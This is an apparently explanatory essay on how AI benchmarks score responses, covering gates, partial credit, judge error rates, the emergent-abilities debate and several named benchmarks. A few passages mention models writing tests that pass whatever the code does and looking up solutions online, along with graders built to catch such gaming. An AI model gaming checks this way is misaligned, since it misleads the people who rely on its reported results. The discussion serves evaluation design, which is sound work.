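The examples so far assume perfect checks. When a check is wrong, the change in score depends on the scoring rule. In the hospital example, each criterion has a weight of 0.2 in the weighted sum. If the program wrongly marks the dosage warning as missing from a perfect summary, the score drops from 1.00 to 0.80 under the weighted sum and from 1.00 to 0 with a gate on the warning. If it wrongly marks the warning as present in a summary that is otherwise perfect, the score rises from 0.80 to 1.00 under the weighted sum and from 0 to 1.00 with the gate.

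Adding gates makes false rejections more likely. If each of ten checks independently rejects 2% of the responses that meet its criterion, a perfect response has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing all ten. With twenty checks, the chance is about 67%. The response's average rubric score is 98% in both cases.

False acceptances behave differently, because a bad response has to get past every check that it should fail. Suppose each of ten checks accepts 10% of the responses that don't meet its criterion and makes no false rejections:

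| Criteria the response really meets | Chance of passing all ten checks | True average score | Expected measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

When a checker wrongly marks failed criteria as met, all-pass scores are inflated mainly by responses that failed only a few criteria. Weighted scores rise most for responses that failed the most criteria, so weak models gain more than strong ones. If a benchmark has only one gate, a single error there is enough to pass a failing response.

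The same reasoning applies to a whole model. If a model meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, a false rejection rate of 2% lowers its all-pass rate from 60% to 49%. A false acceptance rate of 2% raises it by less than one point, because only one criterion in twenty is unmet and can be wrongly accepted. For a model that meets half of the criteria, a false acceptance rate of 20% raises the all-pass rate from 0.1% to only 0.6%, but raises the average from 50% to 60%.

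A lenient enough judge can still badly inflate an all-pass score. Harada and colleagues compared their code checks with GPT-4o as a judge. With five instructions, 57% of responses followed all of them according to the code, and 82% according to the judge. With ten, the figures were 21% and 66%. If the judge's verdicts were independent, an average pass rate of about 96% per instruction would produce that 66%. The true average was 85%, so a roughly 11-point error in the average would have become a 44-point error in the all-pass rate.

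Medical schools have the same difficulty with students who must pass every part of an exam. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 students in Heidelberg who took two written exams and a practical one. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 means no measurement error. But the agreement between the combined result and the result students deserved was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because only seven students failed and so a few wrong decisions lowered it a lot. Students could also retake each part twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, only about half of those below the required standard would fail overall. A benchmark that counts the best of several attempts likewise gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted by mistake.

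### Random errors and systematic errors

Averaging over many responses reduces a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If a judge's mark for each response is off by about 10 points in a random direction, the average over 100 responses is off by only about 1 point. But if the judge gives every response 5 points too many, the average is 5 points too high however many responses there are.

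For yes/no verdicts, designers can run the judge several times and take a majority vote. Suppose the judge rejects a good response 10% of the time, independently on each run. A vote of three runs cuts this to 2.8%, and a vote of five cuts it to 0.9%. With ten such criteria, the chance that a perfect response passes them all rises from 35% with one run to 75% with three and 92% with five. But voting doesn't help if the judge misreads the same 10% of responses on every run.

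Real judges make many errors of the second kind. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item lists. Five of the 130 distinct items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and nearly all the errors were false acceptances. The judge was right on about 95% of individual items, but when an answer needed six items to pass, only 90% of its pass/fail decisions were right, and a gate on its scores let through too many answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also describes systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its position, and notes that common remedies such as combining several prompts don't explicitly model the judge's errors.

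If the error rates are known, designers can correct the score instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the case of a single right-or-wrong verdict. When a model's true accuracy is θ, the false rejection rate is r and the false acceptance rate is a, the judge's average result is

measured accuracy = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a.

With r = 0.1 and a = 0.3, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, and a model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%. The strong model loses points and the weak one gains them, so a true gap of 70 points shrinks to 42. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

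θ = (measured accuracy − a) / (1 − r − a).

This recovers the 90% and the 20%, but it requires measuring r and a. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that measuring them requires a set of responses with human labels. The correction gives wrong results if the designers use the same error rates for two models when the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

Repeated judging can make a strict rule harsher if the designers average the runs before applying the rule. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, runs each judged criterion three times and averages the scores. A task counts as complete at 99.9 points out of 100, so that small numerical differences don't fail a perfect submission. But if a yes/no criterion is worth 5 points and one of the three runs rejects it, an otherwise perfect submission gets 98.3 and fails. If each run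 has a 2% random false rejection rate, the chance of at least one false rejection in three runs is 5.9%. A majority vote would reduce the chance of a false rejection to about 0.1%.

### Why weak models are hard to tell apart

Even with perfect checks, an all-pass score gives little information about models that rarely pass. If a model's true pass rate is p, the standard error of its score on n independent tasks is

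√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a pass rate of 3% on 100 tasks, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, more than half of the score. A model with a true pass rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of passing none of the tasks. If a second model scored 6%, the gap between the two would be only about one standard error of the difference. The benchmark would need around 380 tasks for that gap to be twice its standard error.

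The standard error is actually larger in the middle of the scale, at 5 points for a pass rate of 50%. The trouble near zero is that all-pass scoring squeezes large differences in ability into a narrow range. With ten independent, equally difficult criteria, it does the following:

| Average share of criteria met | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass rate | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

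Under all-pass scoring, a model that meets 50% of the criteria and one that meets 70% score less than 3 points apart. If the score is instead the average share of criteria met, they are 20 points apart, a difference that is easy to detect with 100 tasks.

Small benchmarks also have wide margins of error at higher scores. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses all-pass scoring on 70 questions about professional spreadsheets. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, passes 38.3% of attempts, with a standard error of up to 5.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 30.3%. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the 8-point gap could be as large as the gap itself. Since they answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might separate them better. Running each model more times on the same 70 questions would reduce the error from chance variation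 between attempts, but not the error from which questions the benchmark contains.

Raising the pass mark can create the same problem in a benchmark that didn't have it before. When *EverydayBench* raised its pass mark from 85% to 95%, only 7.38% of runs passed, two configurations had no passing runs, and the ranking became noticeably less stable.

### When partial credit separates models on points nobody values

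Partial credit spreads out the scores of weak models, but the differences may not mean much. In GDP.xlsx, an empty response would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (about a third), such as those for avoiding a named mistake. It would pass no task, because every rubric also requires the response to state something. One model could get a higher average score than another simply by making fewer statements that might be wrong.

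In two biology benchmarks, partial credit was only loosely related to success. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), 5.9% of runs passed the code check on the final result, while 94.2% of the runs with rubric scores scored above zero. The correlation between rubric scores and pass rates was 0.36. Rubric scores also differed between model families after the analysis controlled for the task and whether the run had passed, so part of the score may have reflected a family's style of working.

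In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark for single-cell data analysis, 1,066 of 1,068 runs had a rubric score above zero. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric and failing runs averaged 58.7%. The difference is useful for diagnosis, but failing runs still got more than half of the points on average. *scBench-Long* therefore treats its rubric scores as signs of partial progress and working style, not as measures of scientific correctness.

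Partial credit means more when the criteria are real steps towards the goal. *iOSWorld* (2026) breaks phone tasks into an average of 8.4 steps, and models' average scores range from 29% to 81%. An agent that completes most of the steps has probably learned something useful, even if the user must finish the job. In other tasks, a half-right answer may be worthless or even harmful. *KWBench* (2026), which tests knowledge work, gives the example of a financial model that uses the wrong discount rate.

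### The argument about sudden jumps

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023 about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers could not predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule had produced many of the sudden jumps in score seen as models get larger. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p. If the benchmark gives credit only when all L tokens are right, as all-pass scoring does with criteria, the model's score is roughly p^L. As p rises smoothly with the size of the model,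 p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they kept the answers the same but counted the wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the exact-match rule and added more test problems, the small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a right-or-wrong score for multiple choice. They also created a jump deliberately, by giving image classifiers credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. Classifiers that had improved smoothly then seemed to gain a sudden ability.

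They did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly, and later studies found jumps that the scoring rule doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right answers in two multiple-choice exams. This continuous measure still improved sharply once the models' prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models whose training differed only in its random starting point. The models' results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training.

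*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concluded that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps in behaviour. As of November 2026, the review treated it as an open question which jumps reflect real changes inside the model.

### Reading a trend in a gated benchmark

A steep rise in an all-pass score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden new ability. Gemini 4 Argon scores 28 points higher on GDP.xlsx than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores about 10%. The rubrics have about 11 criteria each. If the criteria were independent and equally difficult, raising the average share of criteria met from about 82% to about 92% would produce that gain. The real averages are probably lower, because failures tend to occur in the same answers. Still, someone who can use only a completely correct answer now gets one nearly four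 times as often, so the newer model is more useful to them even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

The best way to check whether the scoring rule caused a jump in the all-pass rate is to plot that rate next to the average share of criteria met. If the average rises smoothly while the all-pass rate jumps, the scoring rule probably explains the jump. If both jump, something else must explain at least part of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends separating easy tasks from hard ones, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold.

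A flat pass rate can also be misleading. The rate may stay near zero while a model family goes from meeting half of the criteria to meeting 70%. A plateau near the top may be caused by errors in the checks. If each of ten checks independently rejects 2% of good work, even a perfect model will pass only about 82% of the time, and a developer might spend months trying to fix a model when the fault is in the grader.

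## How published benchmarks combine gates and rubric points

Artificial Analysis ranks language models with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. In version 5.0, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis lists these scoring rules:

| Benchmark | Weight | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tests and a judged rubric, with zero for failing any blocking check |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completion of the objective, with no credit after a guardrail violation |
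| GDP.pdf | 5% | Judged rubric, all-pass |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Test suite, pass or fail |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Test suite, pass or fail |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Official grading server |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | A language model compares the answer with the key |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoidance of false answers (5%), as separate components |
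| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Ratings from head-to-head comparisons of task success, analysis and presentation |

FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up 20% of the index, add a gate to another measure. GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench benchmarks, which make up another 30%, use all-pass scoring.

The index itself has no gates, so a model can make up for failing gates in one benchmark by scoring higher in others. A model that failed a blocking check on every FrontierCode task would lose 15 points out of 100, but could still outrank a model that failed none if it did well enough elsewhere. Within AA-Omniscience, one extra point of accuracy also makes up for two extra points on the rate of false answers.

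Scoring tables and design papers show what a benchmark's builders chose, and the more detailed ones explain why, but they are weak evidence that the choices were right.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode on 8 June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The aim is to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change, which means accepting it into the project. Lu and colleagues use six grading methods:

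| Method | What it checks | When the criterion passes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Correct behaviour | All the tests that the grader adds to the project pass |
| Command | Build, style checks and existing features | A shell command finishes without an error |
| Reverse-classical | The model's own tests | Those tests fail on the original code |
| Adaptive classical | Correct behaviour in complex tasks | The tests pass after a language model has adapted them to the solution |
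| Scope | Whether the change touches only what it needs to | The change stays within set limits |
| Prompt | Code quality | A language model's score reaches a threshold |

A common weakness of tests that models write for their own code is that they pass whatever the code does. The reverse-classical method checks for this by running the tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. But a test can easily fail there by accident. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, even if it doesn't check what the function returns. The method therefore also needs to check that the same tests pass on the new code, and even that would not catch a test that only calls the function.

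The scope method can combine code and a language model judge in one criterion. The code can check which files the tested model changed and how many lines it added, and the judge can check whether the edits stayed inside a particular function.

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a blocker. Lu and colleagues allow blockers for performance and scope as well as correctness. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, type safety and readability, whose absence would not necessarily stop a merge.

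The benchmark has two metrics. The pass rate is the share of solutions that pass every blocker. The score is the weighted share of criteria that a solution meets, or zero if it fails a blocker. Blockers carry weight too, so a solution that passes them all scores well above zero even if it meets no other criteria. If the blockers in a task had a combined weight of 0.7, for example, every solution would score either 0 or at least 0.7.

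Dividing a gated score by the pass rate gives the average quality of the solutions that passed, provided that both figures come from the same runs. A model with a score of 30% and a pass rate of 40% would average 0.75 on the work that a maintainer could merge. A model that passes 30% of the time with perfect work would get the same score.

In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 was second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. Because the sets are nested, Claude Opus 4.8's scores imply averages of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. These averages are approximate because Cognition ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported the best level, which may differ between the sets. Still, the model must have cleared every blocker in most of its attempts at the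 easiest tasks, so the gates do not reduce all scores to near zero.

### A zero for how working code is written

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how much can depend on a single blocker. Many parts of the project's code print their own warnings. The model must write a function called LOG_WARNING that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

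A blocker requires the code to send every line of a multi-line warning through LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error. This solution fails the blocker and scores zero, even though a user would see the same text and Lu and colleagues call the two versions "behaviorally the same".

The maintainer has a good reason to object, because the new function is meant to control all warnings from one place. If someone later changed it to write warnings to a file, the model's version would send only the first line of a long warning there and still print the rest on the screen. Tests of current behaviour can't find this fault because it appears only after such a change. This maintainer would not accept the code as submitted, so a zero is the right result if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a maintainer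 would accept it.

The case against the gate is that the fault is small and easy to fix. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could ask the contributor to make the remaining lines go through the function, which would probably take a few minutes. The benchmark has no second round, so the model gets the same score as one that deleted half the project. A cap, which ExpertCrowd-SWE uses for its blockers, would preserve some of the difference between the two.

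The instructions are also ambiguous, because they require the model to use the function wherever the code prints "warning:" followed by a message but don't mention continuation lines. Cognition deliberately keeps its task descriptions short and expects models to infer what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. This makes the task realistic, but the gate then partly tests whether the model guesses one person's standards. Another maintainer might have made the same criterion a non-blocker, which is where Lu and colleagues say style and readability usually belong.

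### The 81% figure and the later versions

Gates make grading errors more serious, and Cognition puts unusual effort into preventing them. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails. The author also writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates good work from bad. A Cognition researcher reviews every task.

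The launch post describes the benefit of this work inconsistently. In one place, it says FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, an older programming benchmark. In another, it says FrontierCode produces 81% fewer "misclassification errors" than "other leading benchmarks". These claims differ because the post counts both false acceptances and false rejections as misclassifications. Suppose an older benchmark made 100 errors of each kind. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% would leave 119 of the 200 errors, a reduction of about 40%. We therefore can't precisely infer from the 81% figure how FrontierCode changes false rejections, which matter most for a model that gets a zero.

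Cognition has revised the benchmark at least twice since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a reference page on the first revision, describes another gate, which gives a run a score of zero if the model looked up the solution on the internet. This gate concerns how the model worked, so even a perfect change can score zero. The page shows the score but not the pass rate, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from passing often and how much from the quality of the passing work.

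Cognition's public leaderboard now shows FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis lists 132 tasks for it and runs each three times. The June scores come from a different set of tasks, so comparing them with version 2.0 scores would not show how much models have improved.

### Gates that carry no points

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 11 long professional projects, such as a refinancing, an audit and a drug safety report. In each project, an agent works through 6 to 21 subtasks, builds on its own earlier files and submits a final package. A language model judges the work against the criteria, and a program calculates the score.

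Most criteria in the final assessment have a positive weight from 1 to 10. Some have a negative weight, which the program deducts if the package has a particular fault. Fatal gates have a weight of zero. Failing one sets the score for the whole project to zero, and passing one earns nothing. If no fatal gate fails, the score is

100 × (positive weights earned − penalties) / (all positive weights),

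with any result below 0 counted as 0. Suppose the positive weights add to 200 and a package earns 150 of them but has a fault with a penalty of 10. It scores 70. If the fault were a fatal gate instead, it would score 0.

Giving gates no weight avoids a side effect of the FrontierCode formula, which awards points for clearing the blockers. A legal package shouldn't earn credit merely for avoiding disastrous mistakes. Passing the gates only allows the other criteria to count, so a poor package that passes can still score close to zero.

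A fatal gate affects only one project's score, and the benchmark score is the average of all 11, but one zero can still change the ranking. In results from autumn 2026, two of the 77 final scores were exactly zero. Kimi K3 received one of them on the refinancing project, where the other six systems scored between 28 and 42. It finished fourth overall with 59.4, one point behind Qwen 3.8 Max, and would have finished third with any score above about 11 on that project.

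A fatal gate is the most likely cause of both zeros, although large penalties could produce the same result. The judge agreed with human experts on 93.3% of 478 decisions about one system's final packages. That figure covers all kinds of criteria, so it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on the fatal gates alone, where an error matters most.

### One criterion as both a gate and a tenth of the score

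In MBABench-2.0, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) grade 101 tasks with a shared list of 129 criteria. Code checks 20 of the criteria and a judge checks the other 109. Between 105 and 126 criteria apply to each task.

The criteria belong to 12 categories, each with a fixed share of the score. Formatting has 36 criteria but only 9.5% of the weight, while accuracy has three criteria and 19%. Adding another formatting criterion would split the same 9.5% among more criteria. This limits double counting from overlapping criteria, at least between categories.

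Within a category, a criterion's share depends on its importance, which the designers rate as 12, 5, 2 or 1. In the accuracy category, final calculation accuracy is rated 12 and requires every answer in the workbook to be right. The category's other two criteria are each rated 5, so final calculation accuracy gets 12/22 of the category's 19%, or 10.4% of the total score. Nine criteria count for only 35% of their normal importance. An agent can largely meet these nine by keeping what was already in the starting file.

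A workbook with a wrong answer can therefore score almost 90%. Poeltl and colleagues warn that the score can look good for an unusable spreadsheet, and that handing back the starting file unchanged would generally earn about 50%. For this reason they lead with a pass rate, in which final calculation accuracy is a gate. To pass, a workbook must also stay within a limit on other violations:

| Importance | Criteria | Checked by the judge | Violations allowed |
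|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 11 | 1, but not final calculation accuracy |
| Highly important | 41 | 35 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 46 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 17 | 2 |

The allowance exists partly because the judge makes mistakes. Experts graded 12 workbooks by hand and found that the judge had wrongly reported violations on 1.82% of the criteria the workbooks met. If those errors were independent and a workbook had to pass all 109 judged criteria, a perfect workbook would pass only about 13.5% of the time (0.9818¹⁰⁹). Poeltl and colleagues calculate that it passes 94.6% of the time with the allowance.

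Some flawed workbooks pass too, because the rule treats real violations the same way as the judge's errors. The judge also missed 11.1% of the real violations in the experts' sample. The designers therefore describe the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

Even with this leniency, the best agent passed only 16% of the tasks in autumn 2026. Average scores were much higher, and Claude Code with the model Fable 5.1 reached 90.1 out of 100 at its highest effort setting. One task asks for a day-by-day model of a company's finances over ten years, then answers to 130 questions. Only Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product answered all 130 correctly, but it still failed the task because its workbook had two "ultra important" violations, one more than the rule allows. It hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and it broke when important inputs changed a lot.

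The gate on correct answers is easier to defend than the LOG_WARNING blocker, because a wrong figure in a valuation can mislead whoever relies on it. The agents also know more about what the graders want, because each one receives a file of house standards that settles conventions such as how to show negative numbers, though it never sees the rubric. Ignoring a written convention is a clearer mistake than failing to guess a maintainer's preference.

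### Keeping rule results and judge results apart

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has four task sets (code, web, office and security) and scores each differently. It does not average across the sets because the scoring methods are not comparable. The Intelligence Index averages benchmarks that differ at least as much, which gives readers a single ranking but makes it hard to interpret what one point on the index means.

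The 50 office tasks keep two scores. The rule score is the share of code checks that the agent's files pass, and the judge score is the share of judged criteria they meet. The judge can see the rule results but can't change them. The benchmark reports both scores and also combines them:

task score = w × rule score + (1 − w) × judge score,

where w is between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the task. With w at 0.70, files that pass every code check and fail every judged criterion score 70%. At 0.95, they score 95%. High weights limit the damage from a biased judge, but they also mean that the quality of the writing or reasoning hardly affects some tasks.

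Neither part is a gate. If a task has 20 code checks and w is 0.80, failing one lowers the combined score by four points, even if that check is for the file the user asked for. A missing file would probably cause several other checks to fail too. A reader who wants to treat the code checks as a gate can use the separate rule score instead of the combined one.

The 70 web tasks do have gates. Failing a fatal item sets the score to zero. Every other failed item deducts 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 from a starting score of 1. These deductions don't shrink for tasks with more items, and the average task has about 11. Five deductions of 0.2 also bring the score to zero, so a web page with many moderate faults can get the same score as one that doesn't work.

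Some of the security tasks have a gate between two steps. An agent must first find a vulnerability in the source code. It moves on to the second step, showing that an attack works, only if its first answer is good enough, so an agent that fails the first step is not tested on the second skill.

### When one failure prevents later checks

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has many more gates of this kind. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a complete business application, such as an online shop or a help desk, from a requirements document that averages 4,363 lines. The benchmark evaluates the applications with 5,370 checks, called nodes. A node can depend on others, so if users can't log in, for example, the evaluator skips the nodes that need a logged-in user.

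A skipped node earns zero but still counts in the total. Ren and colleagues write that skipping prevents the evaluator from penalising a basic failure repeatedly. That is true of the diagnosis, which points to one cause instead of a hundred failed checks, but not of the score, which is the same as if every skipped node had failed. An application that doesn't start loses nearly all its points, however good its code is.

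The gates are also looser because some nodes give partial credit, and a node counts as passed if it earns any points. An agent that completes one of five steps in a prerequisite can therefore unlock the nodes that depend on it.

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 20.68%. The paper calls this figure "Pass@1", which usually means the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt. Here it is the average share of points per task, so it doesn't mean that the agent completed one application in five. The dependencies probably lower the score a great deal. Of 480 parts analysed from applications by two agents, 63.5% belonged to software that never ran stably.

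### What to do when the judge gives no verdict

A judge can also fail to return a verdict, for instance because the service is down. Ren and colleagues remove the affected node from both the points earned and the points available, so a technical fault can't lower an agent's score.

Dropping judged nodes from the total when the judge call fails can raise an agent's score. Suppose code checks are worth 80 points and judged nodes 20, and an agent earns 60 of the 80. If every judge call fails, it scores 60/80, or 75%. If the judge had awarded it 5 of the 20 points, it would have scored 65%. Dropping the nodes raises the score whenever an agent does worse on the judged work than on the rest. That is likely in SaaSBench, where 14 of the 16 combinations of agent and model scored lowest on engineering quality, which includes code organisation and page rendering. The effect should usually be small,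 since only about 7% of the nodes use a judge. The evaluator also records how many points it dropped.

The office tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* score a failed judge call as zero for that criterion, as if the agent had failed it. But if every call fails, the benchmark leaves out the whole attempt. With five judged criteria and w at 0.80, an otherwise perfect attempt loses four points if one call fails and 16 if four fail.

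In DeliverBench, Liu and colleagues try to avoid missing verdicts by asking the judge again. The judge gets up to two attempts at a batch of eight criteria, then considers any unresolved ones individually. They use these retries only to fill in missing verdicts, not to choose more favourable ones. Retrying is the best of the three approaches when the fault is temporary, and it matters most for gates. Treating a missing gate verdict as a failure could give good work a score of zero because of a network fault, while ignoring it could let a serious failure through.

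### How designers decide what to gate

The designers give different reasons for making a criterion strict. Lu and colleagues do so if failing it would lead a maintainer to refuse to merge the change. Ren and colleagues use all-or-nothing nodes for security and similar checks, where any failure invalidates the whole claim. For example, an access control that stops four out of five intruders should not earn 80% of the points. Ren and colleagues give partial credit for work with several useful steps, and use a judge only where code can't decide the result. An all-or-nothing node affects only its own points and those of the nodes that depend on it, so it is weaker than a gate on the whole task.

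These rules concern how much a failure matters. They don't ask how reliably the benchmark can detect it. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, ask both questions. Their system is not a benchmark. It generates several answers to a task, removes any that fail a hard check, and picks the best of the rest. A hard check must pass two tests:

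- It makes few false acceptances, so an answer that passes really is acceptable on that point.
- The requirement is non-negotiable, so breaking it makes the answer invalid whatever its other merits.

The hard checks include whether a program compiles, whether a robot's planned movement is physically possible and whether a cited document exists. A requirement that comes in degrees, such as how far a robot stays from a fragile object, adds to or subtracts from the score instead. Each kind of task has only three hard checks.

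In their experiments, the gains came mainly from the hard checks and from having several answers to compare. Adjusting the weights of the other criteria for each task did no better than weighting them equally. One reason was that the answers that passed the hard checks had very similar scores, so new weights rarely changed which one ranked first. This result supports putting more effort into the hard checks than into the weights when the aim is to choose an answer. The result is weaker evidence about benchmarks, which also have to distinguish between models whose answers differ widely.

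Ramesh and Huang also never use a language model judge as a hard check, because audits have found that judges are sensitive to the order and format of their input. Their rule would exclude every gate in GDP.pdf and any FrontierCode blocker that depends on a judge. It would also prevent the hospital from rejecting a cruel summary, since code can't measure cruelty. It would be better to measure the error rate of each check than to exclude all judges. A judge that reliably recognises a cruel summary makes a better gate than a program that searches for one exact wording of the dosage warning.

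### Why a benchmark gate also needs few false rejections

Neither of the two tests limits false rejections. That is reasonable for a system with several answers to choose from, because it can pick another good answer when one is wrongly rejected. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, independently of one another. If all eight answers to a task are good, the chance that it rejects every one is one in 100 million.

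A benchmark usually grades one answer at a time, so 10% of good answers would score zero with the same check, and adding more gates would make this worse. The selection system can choose among several answers, but that doesn't help when they all share a fault. With Qwen3-Coder, it rejected every answer on four of 25 programming tasks. On three of these, the answers lacked only an import, a line that loads existing code, and the model fixed them after seeing which check had failed. Those rejections were correct, but a check that wrongly rejected a model's usual style would have the same effect.

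Unequal false rejections can also change the ranking. If a gate wrongly rejects 5% of every model's good answers, all pass rates fall by the same proportion and the order stays the same. But suppose model X should pass 60% of the time and model Y 58%, and the gate rejects 5% of X's good answers and 1% of Y's. X then scores 57.0% and Y 57.4%. A benchmark gate therefore needs a false rejection rate that is low and similar across the models being compared.

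This is harder to check because papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Lu and colleagues, like Ramesh and Huang, use it for accepting bad work, while Poeltl and colleagues use it for reporting a violation in good work. A low false positive rate therefore means few false acceptances in FrontierCode but few false rejections in MBABench-2.0.

Several designers test for false rejections by grading a known good solution. Ren and colleagues run the original application through the full set of checks and revise the task if it fails. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* admits a coding task only if the reference solution gets full marks and the untouched project gets no more than 0.3. Grading a reference solution catches checks that no solution could pass, but designers often build the checks around that solution, so a valid one with a different structure may still fail. Cognition requires authors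 to write a second, different solution, which is a better test, though one alternative can't represent every approach a model might take.

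## How accurate code checks are

A program that counts words is *repeatable* because it returns the same number every time it reads the same text. It is *valid* only if its verdict matches what the requirement means. Suppose the hospital sets a 150-word limit, and a summary contains "follow-up" and two other hyphenated words. A program that splits the text only at spaces counts 149 words and accepts the summary, while one that also splits at hyphens counts 152 and rejects it. Both programs are repeatable, but at most one applies the limit as the hospital meant it. Repeating a check can average out a judge's random errors, but it can't correct a program that counts words the wrong way.

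*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how much repeatable programs can disagree. Xin rewrote correct maths answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A program that rejects such a rewrite is wrong, so the test needs no human labels. Of the rewrites each program is supposed to handle, the best of four widely used programs accepted 95.2% and the worst accepted 53.8%. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

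One of the programs also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller, so a test with only small numbers would miss this fault. Models produce these rewrites less often than they appear in Xin's test, so the percentages show where the programs fail but not how many points a model would lose.

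### IFEval's strict and loose rules

IFEval shows that trying to fix such errors can cause problems. Its *strict* rule checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it wrongly rejects the email whose closing line about the cake is partly in bold.

Zhou and colleagues added a *loose* rule so that such responses could pass. It uses three edits, one that removes the formatting marks, one that removes the first line, and one that removes the last line. The program checks the response with no edits, with each edit alone, with each pair, and with all three, which makes eight versions. The response passes if any version passes.

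The loose rule accepts every response that the strict rule accepts, and sometimes more, because the unedited response is one of the eight versions it checks. Some of the extra passes are mistakes. Suppose the hospital's 162-word summary opens with a 13-word dosage warning on its own line. Deleting that line leaves 149 words, so the summary passes the length check, though patients would receive all 162. The loose rule also checks each instruction separately, so the unedited version can pass a check for the warning. The summary then gets credit for both instructions even though no single version follows both.

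Zhou and colleagues reported GPT-4's results under both rules:

| | All instructions in a prompt followed | Individual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 76.89% | 83.57% |
| Loose | 79.30% | 85.37% |

The columns differ because all-pass scoring counts a prompt only if the response follows every instruction in it. The gap is 6.68 points under the strict rule and 6.07 under the loose one. The responses are the same in both rows, so the gap between the rows comes from the checker. It is 2.41 points by prompt and 1.80 by instruction.

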